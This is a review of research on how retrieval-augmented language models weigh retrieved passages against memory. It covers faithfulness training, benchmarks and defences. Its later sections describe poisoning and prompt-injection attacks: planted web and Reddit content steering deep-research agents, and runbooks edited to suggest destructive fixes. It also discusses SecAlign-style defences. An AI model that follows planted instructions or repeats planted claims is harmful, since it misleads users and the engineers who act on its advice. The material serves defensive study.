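CUB covers a wider range of methods. Hagström and colleagues tested seven techniques on 11 language models, using true, false and irrelevant passages. The techniques included prompts, changes to how the model picks its next word, interventions on attention heads, and a version of the KAFT fine-tuning described earlier. For irrelevant passages, the correct response was the answer the model had given without a passage.

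Methods that made models follow false passages more often tended to make them worse at ignoring irrelevant ones. The clearest case is PH3, which can switch off the attention heads that supply remembered facts. With those heads off, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model followed false sentences 96.3% of the time on single-sentence facts, up from 36.0%. But when given an irrelevant sentence, it kept its own answer only 16.7% of the time, down from 79.0%. With ACD, a decoding method that protects against irrelevant text, the model followed false sentences only 2.3% of the time but kept its own answer in 92.7% of the irrelevant cases.

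On questions from Natural Questions with Wikipedia passages, fine-tuning improved the same base model on all three kinds of passage. For the instruction-tuned version, the rate of following true passages fell from 76.2% to 59.6% and the rate of following false ones fell from 65.0% to 52.7%, but robustness to irrelevant passages rose from 31.0% to 48.1%.

Testing on single-sentence facts also overstated how well techniques work. The selected prompts brought every model to at least 92.8% on false single-sentence facts, but on false Wikipedia passages the same kind of prompt selection lowered GPT-4.1's score from 54.2% to 49.2%. Hagström and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their default prompt for single sentences, which contained no instructions.

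None of CUB's seven techniques uses preference pairs, so its results can't predict the effect of DPO. Its accuracy figures also don't measure how often models believe false passages, because the researchers chose prompts and settings by how well they scored on following the passage and never asked the models to put truth first. CUB's reason for including irrelevant passages still applies to any test, since a method that scores very well on false passages may be making the model ignore its memory altogether.

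Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, studied the mistakes such methods make. They used versions of two question-answering datasets, MuSiQue and SQuAD, in which the passage contains a substituted answer, and asked Llama 3.1 8B each question with and without the passage. They counted an over-confidence error when the two answers were the same and wrong, which is the stubborn behaviour Context-DPO is meant to remove. They counted an incorrect match when the answer changed to something in the passage but was still wrong. The table shows both as a share of all questions.

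| Method | MuSiQue: stubborn | MuSiQue: incorrect match | SQuAD: stubborn | SQuAD: incorrect match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6% | 5.2% | 16.4% | 7.1% |
| Prompting, average of two methods | 9.0% | 6.4% | 11.1% | 11.3% |
| Decoding, average of two methods | 7.3% | 14.3% | 9.0% | 16.4% |
| FaithfulRAG | 7.4% | 6.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

The decoding methods reduced stubborn errors by 6 to 7 points but increased incorrect matches by about 9 points. Zhang and colleagues explain that these methods suppress the model's memory without examining how it conflicts with the passage, so the model accepts the passage's claims uncritically. FaithfulRAG avoids most of this by having the model write out what it knows, find the relevant parts of the passage, and reason about the differences before answering.

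Most incorrect matches are closer to misreading than to credulity. The model got 11.2% of the SQuAD questions right without a passage and 69.5% with the altered passage, which is only possible if the substituted answer counts as correct. A model that believes the planted claim therefore succeeds on this test, and an incorrect match means that the model picked some other name from the passage.

The finding still matters for edited passages, because a model trained on ConFiQA's pairs may also learn to pick any name of the right type. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test any preference-trained models. ChatQA-2.0, the only system in their comparison that its developers had fine-tuned to answer from documents, had the fewest incorrect matches (1.6% and 2.0%) and the most stubborn errors. The trade-off may therefore take a different form after training.

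### A test that separates faithfulness from credulity

*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the design that Context-DPO needs. It has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with an "insufficient information" option and three short passages. One passage gives the correct answer. Another is the same text with a wrong answer substituted. The third is true but describes a different year, place or person, and it points to the same wrong answer as the false passage.

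Six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters received the passages with no instruction on how to use them. On questions a model had answered correctly without a passage, the false passage led to the wrong answer 75.4% of the time, and the true passage about something else did so 29.3% of the time.

MisleadQA repeated the test with an instruction to answer only from applicable passages, without correcting them from outside knowledge, which makes the false answer the right response to a false passage. The models gave that answer 69.4% of the time, slightly less than without the instruction, and their accuracy on the correct passage fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. MisleadQA does not test the opposite instruction, to answer truthfully, or compare a model before and after preference training. The following protocol adds both.

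1. **Find out what the model knows.** Ask each question several times without a passage and keep those it always gets right. One correct answer is weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues required a correct answer under three orderings of the options, they kept only 62% of the questions, and the rate at which false passages misled the models fell from 71.1% to 55.3%. Questions the model doesn't know belong in a separate group. *When to Trust Context* (2025) found that models soon rejected altered passages on well-known facts as the alterations became more extreme, but went along with them more than 70% of the time on weakly known ones.
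2. **Prepare four versions of each question.** They have no passage, a true one, a false one and an irrelevant one. The false passage should differ from the true one only in the answer, and neither the facts nor the editing method should come from the training set. The irrelevant passage needs checking. Hagström and colleagues found 244 supposedly irrelevant passages, 14% of one set, that led most of their models to the correct answer. It is worth the trouble, because irrelevant documents can do real damage: in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), they cut a model's accuracy by 30% to 40% compared with no documents at all.
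3. **Ask each version under two instructions.** The strict one tells the model to answer only from the passage and to decline if the answer isn't there. The truthful one tells it to give the true answer and warns that the passage may be wrong. Both need several wordings, since a single prompt can move some models from one extreme to the other. They also need to be explicit. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* found that merely telling a model to be a helpful assistant changed its faithfulness gap by 5 points or less in nearly every case.
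4. **Sort the responses.** The categories are the true answer, the passage's false answer, an abstention and anything else. A response that attributes the claim ("according to the passage") should be counted apart from one that asserts it, as Sutradhar and Roger did.
5. **Run the same test on the model before training.** Many models already accept false passages, so only the change can be blamed on the pairs.

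The next table shows invented results for two models on questions that both can answer without a passage. Each score is the percentage of responses that were correct under the instruction given.

| Instruction | Passage | Right response | Good model | Credulous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Abstain | 94 | 90 |
| Strict | True | The passage's answer | 97 | 98 |
| Strict | False | The passage's answer | 94 | 96 |
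| Strict | Irrelevant | Abstain | 90 | 52 |
| Truthful | None | The true answer | 97 | 97 |
| Truthful | True | The true answer | 98 | 98 |
| Truthful | False | The true answer | 85 | 12 |
| Truthful | Irrelevant | The true answer | 93 | 61 |

The credulous model would score slightly higher, 96 against 94, on a test like ConFiQA, which rewards following a false passage. The two models would score the same on a test like TruthfulQA, because both score 97 without a passage. Their answers differ when they are given a false passage with the truthful instruction. The results with irrelevant passages also show that the credulous model tends to take an answer from whatever text it has.

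Accuracy alone doesn't show how a model failed on the false passages, so it helps to compute the share of responses that give the passage's false answer. Call this share $F$ and suppose that under the truthful instruction it is 9% for the good model and 84% for the credulous one, with the remaining responses abstaining or giving some other answer. The effect of the instruction is then

$$F_{\text{strict}} - F_{\text{truthful}}$$

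which is 94 − 9 = 85 points for the good model and 96 − 84 = 12 points for the credulous one. A small difference is not proof of credulity, however. A stubborn model that gave the passage's answer 15% of the time under the strict instruction and 3% under the truthful one would also score 12. $F_{\text{truthful}}$ has to be high as well.

With 400 known questions, the margin of error on each share is at most about 5 points, which is small enough to detect a failure of this size. Whether Context-DPO caused the failure depends on how often the untrained model gave the false answer under the same truthful instruction. If it already did so 80% of the time, training added 4 points, and most of the failure existed before training.

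## Planted and hostile documents

So far the false passages have come from researchers. In a real system, someone may plant a page to make the model give a particular answer. A hostile page can contain three things, alone or together:

- *A false claim*, such as a statement that a shop accepts returns for 90 days when its policy allows 14.
- *Text shaped for retrieval*, which makes the page rank highly for certain questions. It acts on the retriever, before the language model reads anything.
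- *An embedded instruction*, a command meant for the model, such as one to drop the user's question and recommend another shop. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

### How edited passages resemble planted ones

Training on edited passages mainly affects how a model handles false claims. It does not change the retriever, so a planted page is no more likely to reach the model. ConFiQA's passages also aren't built to contain commands, so its pairs don't teach a model to obey or ignore embedded instructions. A model trained to defer to passages could still become more likely to follow commands in them, but there is no direct evidence either way.

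The chance that a planted claim ends up in an answer is the chance that the retriever returns the page, multiplied by the chance that the model then repeats the claim. If the retriever returns a planted page 60% of the time, the attacker's success rate depends on how often the model follows false passages. Before Context-DPO training, Qwen2-7B followed 24% of ConFiQA's false single-fact passages, which would give a success rate of about 14%. After training it followed 74%, which would give about 45%. These estimates are rough because ConFiQA supplies one passage and real systems supply several. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that planting five malicious passages per question, in a collection of millions, can push attack success to roughly 90%.

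A planted false claim looks to the model just like an edited training passage, because both are relevant text that answers the question wrongly. They differ in who wrote them and why, but the input doesn't include that information. Training on a one-sided pair set therefore rewards the response an attacker wants. Planted text may read better than the training passages, since an attacker has no reason to leave in slips like "Amritsar, Illinois". *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that attackers design these documents to seem relevant, fluent and plausible, so a defence that examines only the surface of the text relies on something the attacker controls.

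### Misleading passages and answers the model knows

Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, measured how often passages turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Without passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 TruthfulQA questions correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. Both models then answered again with three passages, of which zero to three were false. The genuine passages came from a Wikipedia search that included the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the false ones, with instructions to contradict the correct answer subtly and in an encyclopedic tone. The prompt told the models to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

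The table shows how often each model went wrong on questions it had answered correctly from memory.

| False passages (out of three) | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| 1 | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Replacing all three genuine passages with false ones raised the error rate by 19 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Llama. A single false passage added only about three wrong answers for each model, which could be due to chance.

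The models failed on about 40% of known questions even with genuine passages. Yigit-Sert suggests that some of these passages were noisy or incomplete. The grading also counted a response as wrong if it didn't state the correct fact, so a model that said it found no answer in the passages would have been marked wrong.

The confidence ratings support this explanation. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each response as hedged (0), neutral (1) or definitive (2). For both models, wrong answers averaged about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three genuine ones. On this scale, a gap that large means that at least 59% of the wrong answers were hedged with genuine passages and at least 59% were definitive with false ones. So the false passages did more harm than the error rates alone show, because they replaced hedged wrong answers with confident ones. In one example, the stated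 number of neurons in the human brain changed from 86 billion to 97 billion, with no sign of doubt.

Both models are old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tried 15 attacks with planted documents on each of five models. The attacks succeeded 7 times against GPT-5.3, 9 times against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 times against Llama 4. With so few attempts, the difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude means little. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) describes a case in which fabricated evidence increased GPT-5's belief in a false claim and changed the advice it gave.

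### Invented stories on Reddit

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search falsely reported that President Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI* (Dellinger, 2026) draws on Futurism's reporting to trace the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write misinformation for AI systems to pick up. *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, by the Swiss journalist Schurter (2026), describes the story as deliberate sabotage meant to draw attention to problems with AI. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini.

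AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that the answer seemed to have been corrected by August. Reddit told the magazine it had not acted against the forum because the forum's content is clearly satire.

A model couldn't have settled this question from memory. Retrieval is meant to supply news from after the end of training, such as a death or the change of chief executive at Twitter. But the text gave reasons for doubt. One post said that Vice President Vance had infected Trump with a bite, and that Vance was born in 2001 and had died at 205. Training on absurd edits rewards a model for overlooking clues like these.

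Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied the same weakness under controlled conditions. Deep-research agents run many web searches and write a report with citations. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, all using GPT-4o mini. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where the public writes the content, mostly Reddit, and the same few pages kept coming up for related questions.

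The researchers intercepted the search results and added a short sentence promoting an invented product or business to one page per topic, without posting anything online. When the altered result reached the system, the invented name appeared in 38% to 51% of the reports, depending on the system. One report called a fictitious restaurant near Austin "highly recommended". Across all runs, including those in which the page never came up, the attack worked 22% to 37% of the time. It was much less effective for an invented cryptocurrency (0% to 30% of reports that had received the altered result) than for a roadside assistance service (45% to 100%). The researchers suspect that the model was less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency, but each of these figures comes from only a few questions.

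Because the names were invented, the model had no memory that contradicted the claim. The main reason to doubt it was that only one comment supported it. A model can therefore pass every test on well-known facts and still be misled by this attack.

The planted text was also hard to detect. Snippets containing it scored as slightly more natural than ordinary posts on three automatic measures, so a filter that removes odd-looking text would have discarded genuine posts and kept the planted ones. Blocking all the public-content sites prevented the attack but also removed useful advice from real people.

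After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of Reddit forums on medical supplements reported that people were already trying such attacks. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 supplement questions through one of the systems, and a compound that does not exist appeared in 46 of the reports. They did not attack commercial agents, which would have required posting false text on the live web. The commercial agents' exposure probably varies, since 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research went to such sites, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's equivalent.

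### Pairs that reject obedience to the document

Preference training can also teach a model to ignore instructions planted in a document. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) took ordinary training examples, each with an instruction and some data, and inserted an instruction from another example into the data. In their illustration, the user asks for a Python function, the data describes the task of determining whether a number is prime, and the inserted text is "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer is the function, and the rejected answer is "No, dinosaurs are extinct."

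The loss is the same DPO formula that Bi and colleagues used, but here the rejected answer is the one that obeys the document.

| | Edited-passage pair (ConFiQA) | Embedded-instruction pair (SecAlign) |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the document | Replaces a fact | Adds an instruction |
| Preferred answer | Adopts the new fact | Does the user's task |
| Rejected answer | Keeps to the remembered fact | Obeys the added instruction |
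| Easiest bad habit to learn | Copying any claim | Ignoring anything that looks like an instruction |

Training against rejected answers made a large difference when Chen and colleagues compared SecAlign with StruQ, an earlier defence that trains only on the good answer. Attacks in which software searches for the most effective wording succeeded against Llama 3 8B 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The researchers explain that raising the probability of one good answer has little effect on the vast number of other possible answers, including the one that obeys the planted instruction. The problem is smaller with edited passages, where the two answers often differ only in a name, than with planted instructions, where they can have as little in common as a Python function and a remark about dinosaurs.

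*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, found that SecAlign had taught a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to ignore whatever instruction came last, even the user's own, because SecAlign always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data. When a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, it returned an empty reply. It completed only 15.5% of tasks on AgentDojo, a test of tasks that require tools. Putting about half of the inserted instructions at the start of the data raised this to 84.5%, and attacks still succeeded only 1.9% of the time. Training on edited passages carries a similar risk of teaching shortcuts.

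The same paper supports training on answers the model wrote itself. Attacks in the SEP benchmark succeeded 4.0% of the time after this training, compared with 36.2% when GPT-5, a stronger model, wrote the answers.

These defences remain incomplete. Attacks with software-optimised wording succeeded 47% of the time against Meta-SecAlign's 70B model, and Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, report that newer attacks tailored to the defence succeed nearly 100% of the time. They generate strong attacks for training and replace the DPO loss with one meant to keep the model's answer the same when someone inserts an instruction. Training on the stronger attacks cut success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new loss cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

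*SecOPD* (2026) instead gives feedback on each token, encouraging those that fit the user's task and suppressing those that appear only because of the injection. In one example, the user asked for an explanation of biodiversity, and the document contained an instruction to add a sentence with the word "winter". The Meta-SecAlign model explained biodiversity and then added the sentence, while the SecOPD model gave only the explanation.

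### Believing a document's facts and ignoring its orders

Training a model to follow retrieved passages is compatible in principle with training it to ignore instructions planted in them. A model that follows documents strictly should change its answer when someone changes the relevant fact, but not when someone adds an instruction. SecAlign's preferred answers also use the document's contents, since the model can't write the function without reading the task there.

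Meta-SecAlign tested whether models could rewrite sentences phrased as commands without carrying them out. The trained 70B model did this correctly 78.9% of the time and the untrained one 19.8%. In a second test, with instructions scattered through 11,000 news articles, the untrained model obeyed them in 52.9% of cases and the trained model in none. The training evidently made the model better at treating commands as text to work on. Neither test measured whether the model would accept a document's claim that contradicted its memory, and these papers don't combine the two kinds of pairs.

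If developers combine the two kinds, they should probably mix them in one training run, since Wu and colleagues found that training on one after the other damaged abilities that mixing preserved.

A model trained to believe the facts in documents and ignore the orders is still vulnerable, because a claim can work like an order. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) describes a system that helps engineers diagnose failures in computing clusters by consulting runbooks, which are documents that set out repair procedures. Without addressing the model, an attacker who can edit a runbook could write that the correct fix for a fault is some destructive action, and the model may then recommend that action to an engineer. The model would have no reason to refuse, since the sentence is a statement about repairs. A filter that rejects any document containing instructions wouldn't work well either, because runbooks are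 meant to give instructions.

The SecAlign methods also depend on the system labelling retrieved text as untrusted data. The model can use this label to decide whose instructions to follow but not which claims are true, because accurate and planted passages both get it.

### No tests yet on planted documents

Nobody seems to have published a test of Context-DPO, or a similar model trained for faithfulness, on planted documents. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared seven defences, but none was a model trained to follow its passages. In one attack on Natural Questions, the planted answer appeared 62% of the time with no defence. InstructRAG, which has the model explain how the documents support its answer, only reduced this to 57%. TrustRAG, which screens the retrieved documents, was the best defence. It reduced the rate to 5% and raised accuracy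 from 27% to 68%.

ConFiQA is the closest substitute for a test with planted documents, since each item resembles a planted claim that the retriever has returned alone. It doesn't cover cases where genuine passages compete with the false one, or where an attacker has written the passage to persuade. A proper test would give the model collections with and without planted passages, before and after faithfulness training. The clean collection matters because a method can block some attacks and still introduce new wrong answers, as *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) found for defences against poisoning.

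## Adding passages that do not answer the question

Every ConFiQA passage contains an answer to its question, so the training pairs include no passages that the model should ignore. The model can give the preferred answer in every pair by copying a name of the right type from the passage. Real retrievers often return pages that are on topic but don't answer the question, and a model that has learned to copy this way would still take an answer from them. The simplest fix is to add such pages to the training pairs, with a preferred answer that doesn't come from the page.

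The right choice for that preferred answer is less obvious. If a user asks in 2020 who runs Twitter and the passage only describes the company's offices, a model could answer "Dorsey" from memory or decline to answer. KnowPO, which Zhang and colleagues tested on Baichuan2-7B and Llama2-13B, trains models to answer from memory. The training experiments in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, which introduced PFaithBench, reward models for declining.

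### How KnowPO builds its pairs

KnowPO is meant to teach a model both to follow a document that answers the question and to rely on its memory otherwise. Zhang and colleagues build the data in four steps.

1. They ask the model each question without documents, allowing it to reply "I don't know", and record its remembered answer.
2. They choose an answer that conflicts with it. This can be the true answer, if the model's memory is wrong, or a plausible false one that GPT-4 invents, such as Lyon for the capital of France.
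3. They assemble four documents from SQuAD 2.0. A conflicting input has one document that supports the conflicting answer, one on the same topic that doesn't answer the question, and two on other topics. An irrelevant input has two documents on related topics, which human annotators judged unable to answer the question, and two on unrelated topics. They then shuffle the documents.
4. They add a preferred and a rejected answer.

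Both kinds of input contain two documents on the question's topic and two on other topics, so the model can't tell the two kinds apart by topic alone. The training set has 11,000 conflicting inputs and 7,700 irrelevant ones.

The paper's example dates from July 2024, just after President Biden withdrew from the election. The question asks who the Democratic candidate is, and the answer the model learned in training is Biden. The conflicting documents name Kamala Harris as the presumed nominee and list possible running mates, including Mark Kelly. The irrelevant documents describe the 1968 election, when Hubert Humphrey replaced Lyndon Johnson.

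| Documents | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Error that the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | Kamala Harris | Joe Biden | Ignoring a useful document |
| Conflicting | Kamala Harris | Mark Kelly | Taking the wrong name from the documents |
| Irrelevant | Joe Biden | Hubert Humphrey | Using a useless document |

The rejected answer "Joe Biden" is the one the model remembers. GPT-4 supplies "Mark Kelly" and "Hubert Humphrey" because it is told to pick a wrong but plausible answer from the documents. Unlike ConFiQA's pairs, these pairs penalise the shortcut of choosing any name of the right type.

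Some of the conflicting documents are also true, as in this example, so the model can't rely on the other shortcut that ConFiQA allows, which is to avoid the true answer.

### Adherence and robustness

Zhang and colleagues report adherence, the share of conflicting inputs on which the model gives the document's answer, and robustness, the share of irrelevant inputs on which it gives its remembered answer. The table shows both as percentages on questions from SQuAD 2.0.

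| Method | Baichuan2-7B: adherence | Baichuan2-7B: robustness | Llama2-13B: adherence | Llama2-13B: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.5 | 9.8 | 52.7 | 12.0 |
| Prompt asking for the narrator's opinion | 53.7 | 8.6 | 60.8 | 10.6 |
| KAFT | 58.8 | 21.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| KnowPO without matched answer lengths | 54.5 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 |
| KnowPO | 80.6 | 38.8 | 76.1 | 44.6 |

The prompt raised adherence but slightly lowered robustness. KAFT, which already mixed relevant and irrelevant passages, improved both, and KnowPO improved both further. Robustness also rose on tests from other groups. For Baichuan2-7B, it rose from 24.0% to 37.0% on RGB, from 7.7% to 39.7% on KNOT, and from 10.7% to 24.1% on the Chinese medical questions.

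KnowPO's robustness is still low in absolute terms. Given four useless documents, the trained Baichuan2-7B abandoned its remembered answer 61% of the time. Zhang and colleagues don't break down the responses it gave instead, which could be names from the documents, refusals or different guesses from memory. The score also counts a remembered answer as a success whether or not it is true, so robustness can rise without any gain in accuracy.

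### Pair ratios and answer lengths

Pairs that discourage ignoring a useful document train the model to rely more on its documents, while pairs that discourage using a useless one train it to rely more on its memory. Zhang and colleagues tested ratios of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 between these two groups on Baichuan2-7B. As the share of pairs favouring the documents grew, adherence rose and robustness fell.

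As the ratio rose above 1, adherence improved more slowly and robustness dropped faster. As it fell below 1, towards memory, each gain in robustness came with a larger loss of adherence. The final ratio was therefore 1:1, which improved both scores compared with supervised training alone.

Differences in answer length also upset the balance between adherence and robustness. Without the rewriting that matches the lengths of preferred and rejected answers, Baichuan2-7B relied more on its memory, as it would have with too many irrelevant inputs. Its adherence fell by 26 points, and its robustness rose by about 5.

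Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to prefer longer answers. This fits the irrelevant inputs, where the preferred answer is the remembered one, which is longer. On conflicting inputs, however, the remembered answer is rejected, so those pairs should have taught the model to prefer shorter answers. The preference for longer answers was evidently stronger, but the experiment doesn't show why.

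Each rewritten answer begins by either citing the documents or dismissing them. In the pair that prefers Harris to Biden, one answer cites them and the other dismisses them, so the loss acts on the model's judgement of the documents as well as on the name. The answers in the pair that prefers Harris to Kelly differ only in the name.

KnowPO still rewards the model for following a false document that answers the question. Zhang and colleagues define a conflict as any disagreement between the document and the model's memory, and allow both to be wrong. The irrelevant inputs train the model to follow a document based on whether it contains an answer, and a well-made planted page always contains one. Every conflicting document in RGB and KNOT is false, so when Baichuan2-7B's adherence on RGB rose from 65.0% to 93.5%, the model also repeated more falsehoods.

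Their check for retained falsehoods doesn't bear on this because it ran without documents. Its result of under 5% counts both falsehoods the models absorbed and mistakes they corrected, because some of the conflicting answers were true.

### The same question with and without the evidence

Adherence and robustness are measured on separate sets of inputs, so a model could score reasonably on both without reading the passages closely, for example by reacting to the style of the question. PFaithBench controls for this by asking each question twice, once with a passage that contains the answer and once with nearly the same text but without the key information.

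One example question is when Massachusetts first required children to attend school. The sufficient passage contains the phrase "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one omits "in Massachusetts in 1852". The rest of the text, a list of Supreme Court cases on private schooling, is the same in both.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* builds 3,344 such questions from three sources:

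- 1,000 *multi-hop* questions, which need facts from more than one passage. The researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one.
- 762 *single-hop* questions from SQuAD, each with one passage. A language model rewrote the passage to remove the answer, and two postgraduate students checked the result.
- 791 ConFiQA questions, each tested with both the true passage and the edited one. The insufficient versions came from the same rewriting and checking.

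The researchers instructed all the models to answer only from the supplied text and to reply "I don't know" when it was insufficient. They measured two errors, answering without enough evidence (over-answering) and abstaining when the evidence was there (over-abstention).

They report results for 39 models, or 27 if the thinking and non-thinking modes of the same model are counted together. They count 35 of the 39 as biased towards answering, although their table of averages shows only 34 with more over-answering than over-abstention. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32.6% of the questions with insufficient evidence and abstained on 7.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Olmo 3 7B had the opposite bias, answering 12.2% of the former and abstaining on 48.4% of the latter.

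Letting a model think before answering often increased over-answering. The rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6% for Qwen3.6 27B, but fell from 32.1% to 17.3% for Qwen3.5 9B.

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning encourages this bias when it rewards correct answers and treats a justified abstention as a wrong answer. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) makes the same argument about agents that search the web in several steps. Their training mostly rewards correctness, so they tend to answer even when the search has failed.

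### Rewarding abstention

To correct the bias, the PFaithBench researchers used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. Unlike DPO, it needs no prepared answers. The model writes several answers to the same input, a rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. The score that drives the update is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

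where $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. The rewards are as follows.

| Passage | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose the model writes four responses to a question with a sufficient passage. Two are correct, one is wrong and one is an abstention, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.83. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.9 for each correct answer, −0.3 for the wrong answer and −1.5 for the abstention, so the update mainly discourages abstaining. If all four responses had the same reward, the group would not change the model.

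With an insufficient passage, a correct answer from memory costs as much as a wrong one. With a sufficient passage, a wrong answer is better than none. The rewards therefore imply how sure a model should be before it answers. Let $s$ be the probability that the passage is sufficient and $c$ the chance of answering correctly if it is. Answering earns $sc - (1-s)$ on average and abstaining earns $(1-s) - s$, so answering pays when

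$$s > \frac{2}{3+c}$$

A model that always reads a sufficient passage correctly ($c = 1$) should answer when $s$ is above 50%, and one that reads it correctly half the time ($c = 0.5$) should answer when $s$ is above 57%.

The researchers also tried a stricter reward that deducts a full point for a wrong answer when the passage is sufficient. The threshold then becomes $1/(1+c)$, which is 67% for a model that is right half the time. As expected from this threshold, the stricter reward led to more abstention when answerable examples were scarce. With 25% answerable examples in training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 52.3% of ConFiQA's true, sufficient passages, compared with 11.4% under the lenient reward.

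### Matched and mismatched sources

The researchers trained the same model on three versions of the data. In the matched version, every question had both a sufficient and an insufficient passage. In the other two, the sufficient passages came from one dataset and the insufficient ones from another. The training passages were either genuine or had the answer removed, so none contained invented facts.

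The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. Correct switching means that the model answered when given the sufficient passage and abstained when given the insufficient one.

| Training data | Multi-hop: over-answering | Multi-hop: over-abstention | Multi-hop: correct switching | Single-hop: over-answering | Single-hop: over-abstention | Single-hop: correct switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
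| None | 56.6 | 6.5 | 37.7 | 45.4 | 6.0 | 49.9 |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-hop | 63.4 | 2.6 | 34.2 | 1.4 | 61.7 | 37.1 |
| Sufficient single-hop, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3 | 95.6 | 2.7 | 83.2 | 1.1 | 16.0 |
| Matched | 18.1 | 10.6 | 71.5 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 79.1 |

When the answerable and unanswerable training examples came from different datasets, the model largely learned to recognise the dataset. If every multi-hop training example required an answer, it answered multi-hop questions whether or not the passages contained the evidence, and if every one required abstention, it abstained on almost all of them.

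The ConFiQA results suggest that the model could recognize a dataset from its format. The model had not trained on ConFiQA, but after training on sufficient single-hop and insufficient multi-hop examples, it over-answered on 83.2% of the true ConFiQA items and 85.2% of the edited ones. These rates are nearly the same as its rate on single-hop questions, and ConFiQA items with one short passage look much like SQuAD items.

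Correct switching requires a model to answer when it should, but the answer doesn't have to be right. Under the stricter measure, which also requires a correct answer, matched training raised the multi-hop score from 30.0% to 61.0%. Matched data gave the best switching for all four models on all four test sets, though its advantage over mismatched data varied. On multi-hop questions, Qwen3 4B improved from 44.1% to between 56% and 58% with mismatched sources and to 68.8% with matched ones. The training had little effect on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

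KnowPO takes both kinds of input from SQuAD 2.0, which should rule out the simplest version of this shortcut. But Zhang and colleagues don't describe using the same questions in both, so a model might still be able to tell the type from the question. Word replacement is another cue, because it appears in some of the conflicting documents and none of the irrelevant ones. PFaithBench's matched design has a similar weakness, because a language model wrote the insufficient single-hop passages but not the sufficient ones.

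Matched training also made the models follow false passages more often. On the edited ConFiQA passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave the false answer 29.6% of the time before training and 47.0% after, though it had not been trained on any edited facts. Giving the passage's answer is correct when the model is told to answer only from the passage. This also means teaching a model to abstain does not protect it from a false passage that answers the question.

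### The proportion of answerable examples

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* also varied the share of training examples whose passage was sufficient to answer the question. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's results, in per cent, averaged over the four test sets.

| Answerable examples in training | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 | 74.4 | 22.8 |
| 25% | 16.3 | 15.7 | 69.3 |
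| 50% | 13.1 | 14.5 | 73.4 |
| 75% | 37.4 | 5.8 | 57.7 |
| 100% | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The model almost never abstained when trained only on answerable examples, so a training set without insufficient passages can completely remove the ability to abstain. An equal mix of answerable and unanswerable examples gave the best switching, which agrees with the 1:1 ratio that Zhang and colleagues chose.

An equal mix isn't necessarily best for a deployed system, however, because the benchmark contains equal numbers of sufficient and insufficient passages. If 90% of retrieved passages are sufficient and both errors matter equally, the model trained on 50% answerable examples would make one of these errors on 14.4% of questions, compared with 9.0% for the model trained on 75%. The second model is better whenever more than about 74% of passages are sufficient. In medicine or law, where an unsupported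 answer does more harm than a refusal, that threshold would be higher.

### Answering from memory or abstaining

KnowPO and PFaithBench both give a passage containing an answer priority over memory, but they differ when no passage contains one. KnowPO's prompt tells the model to use its own expertise if the supplied information is irrelevant, while PFaithBench's prompt tells it to use only the supplied text. The behaviour preferred under each method therefore counts as an error under the other. A model that answered "Dorsey" from memory would count as robust under KnowPO's measure and as over-answering under PFaithBench's.

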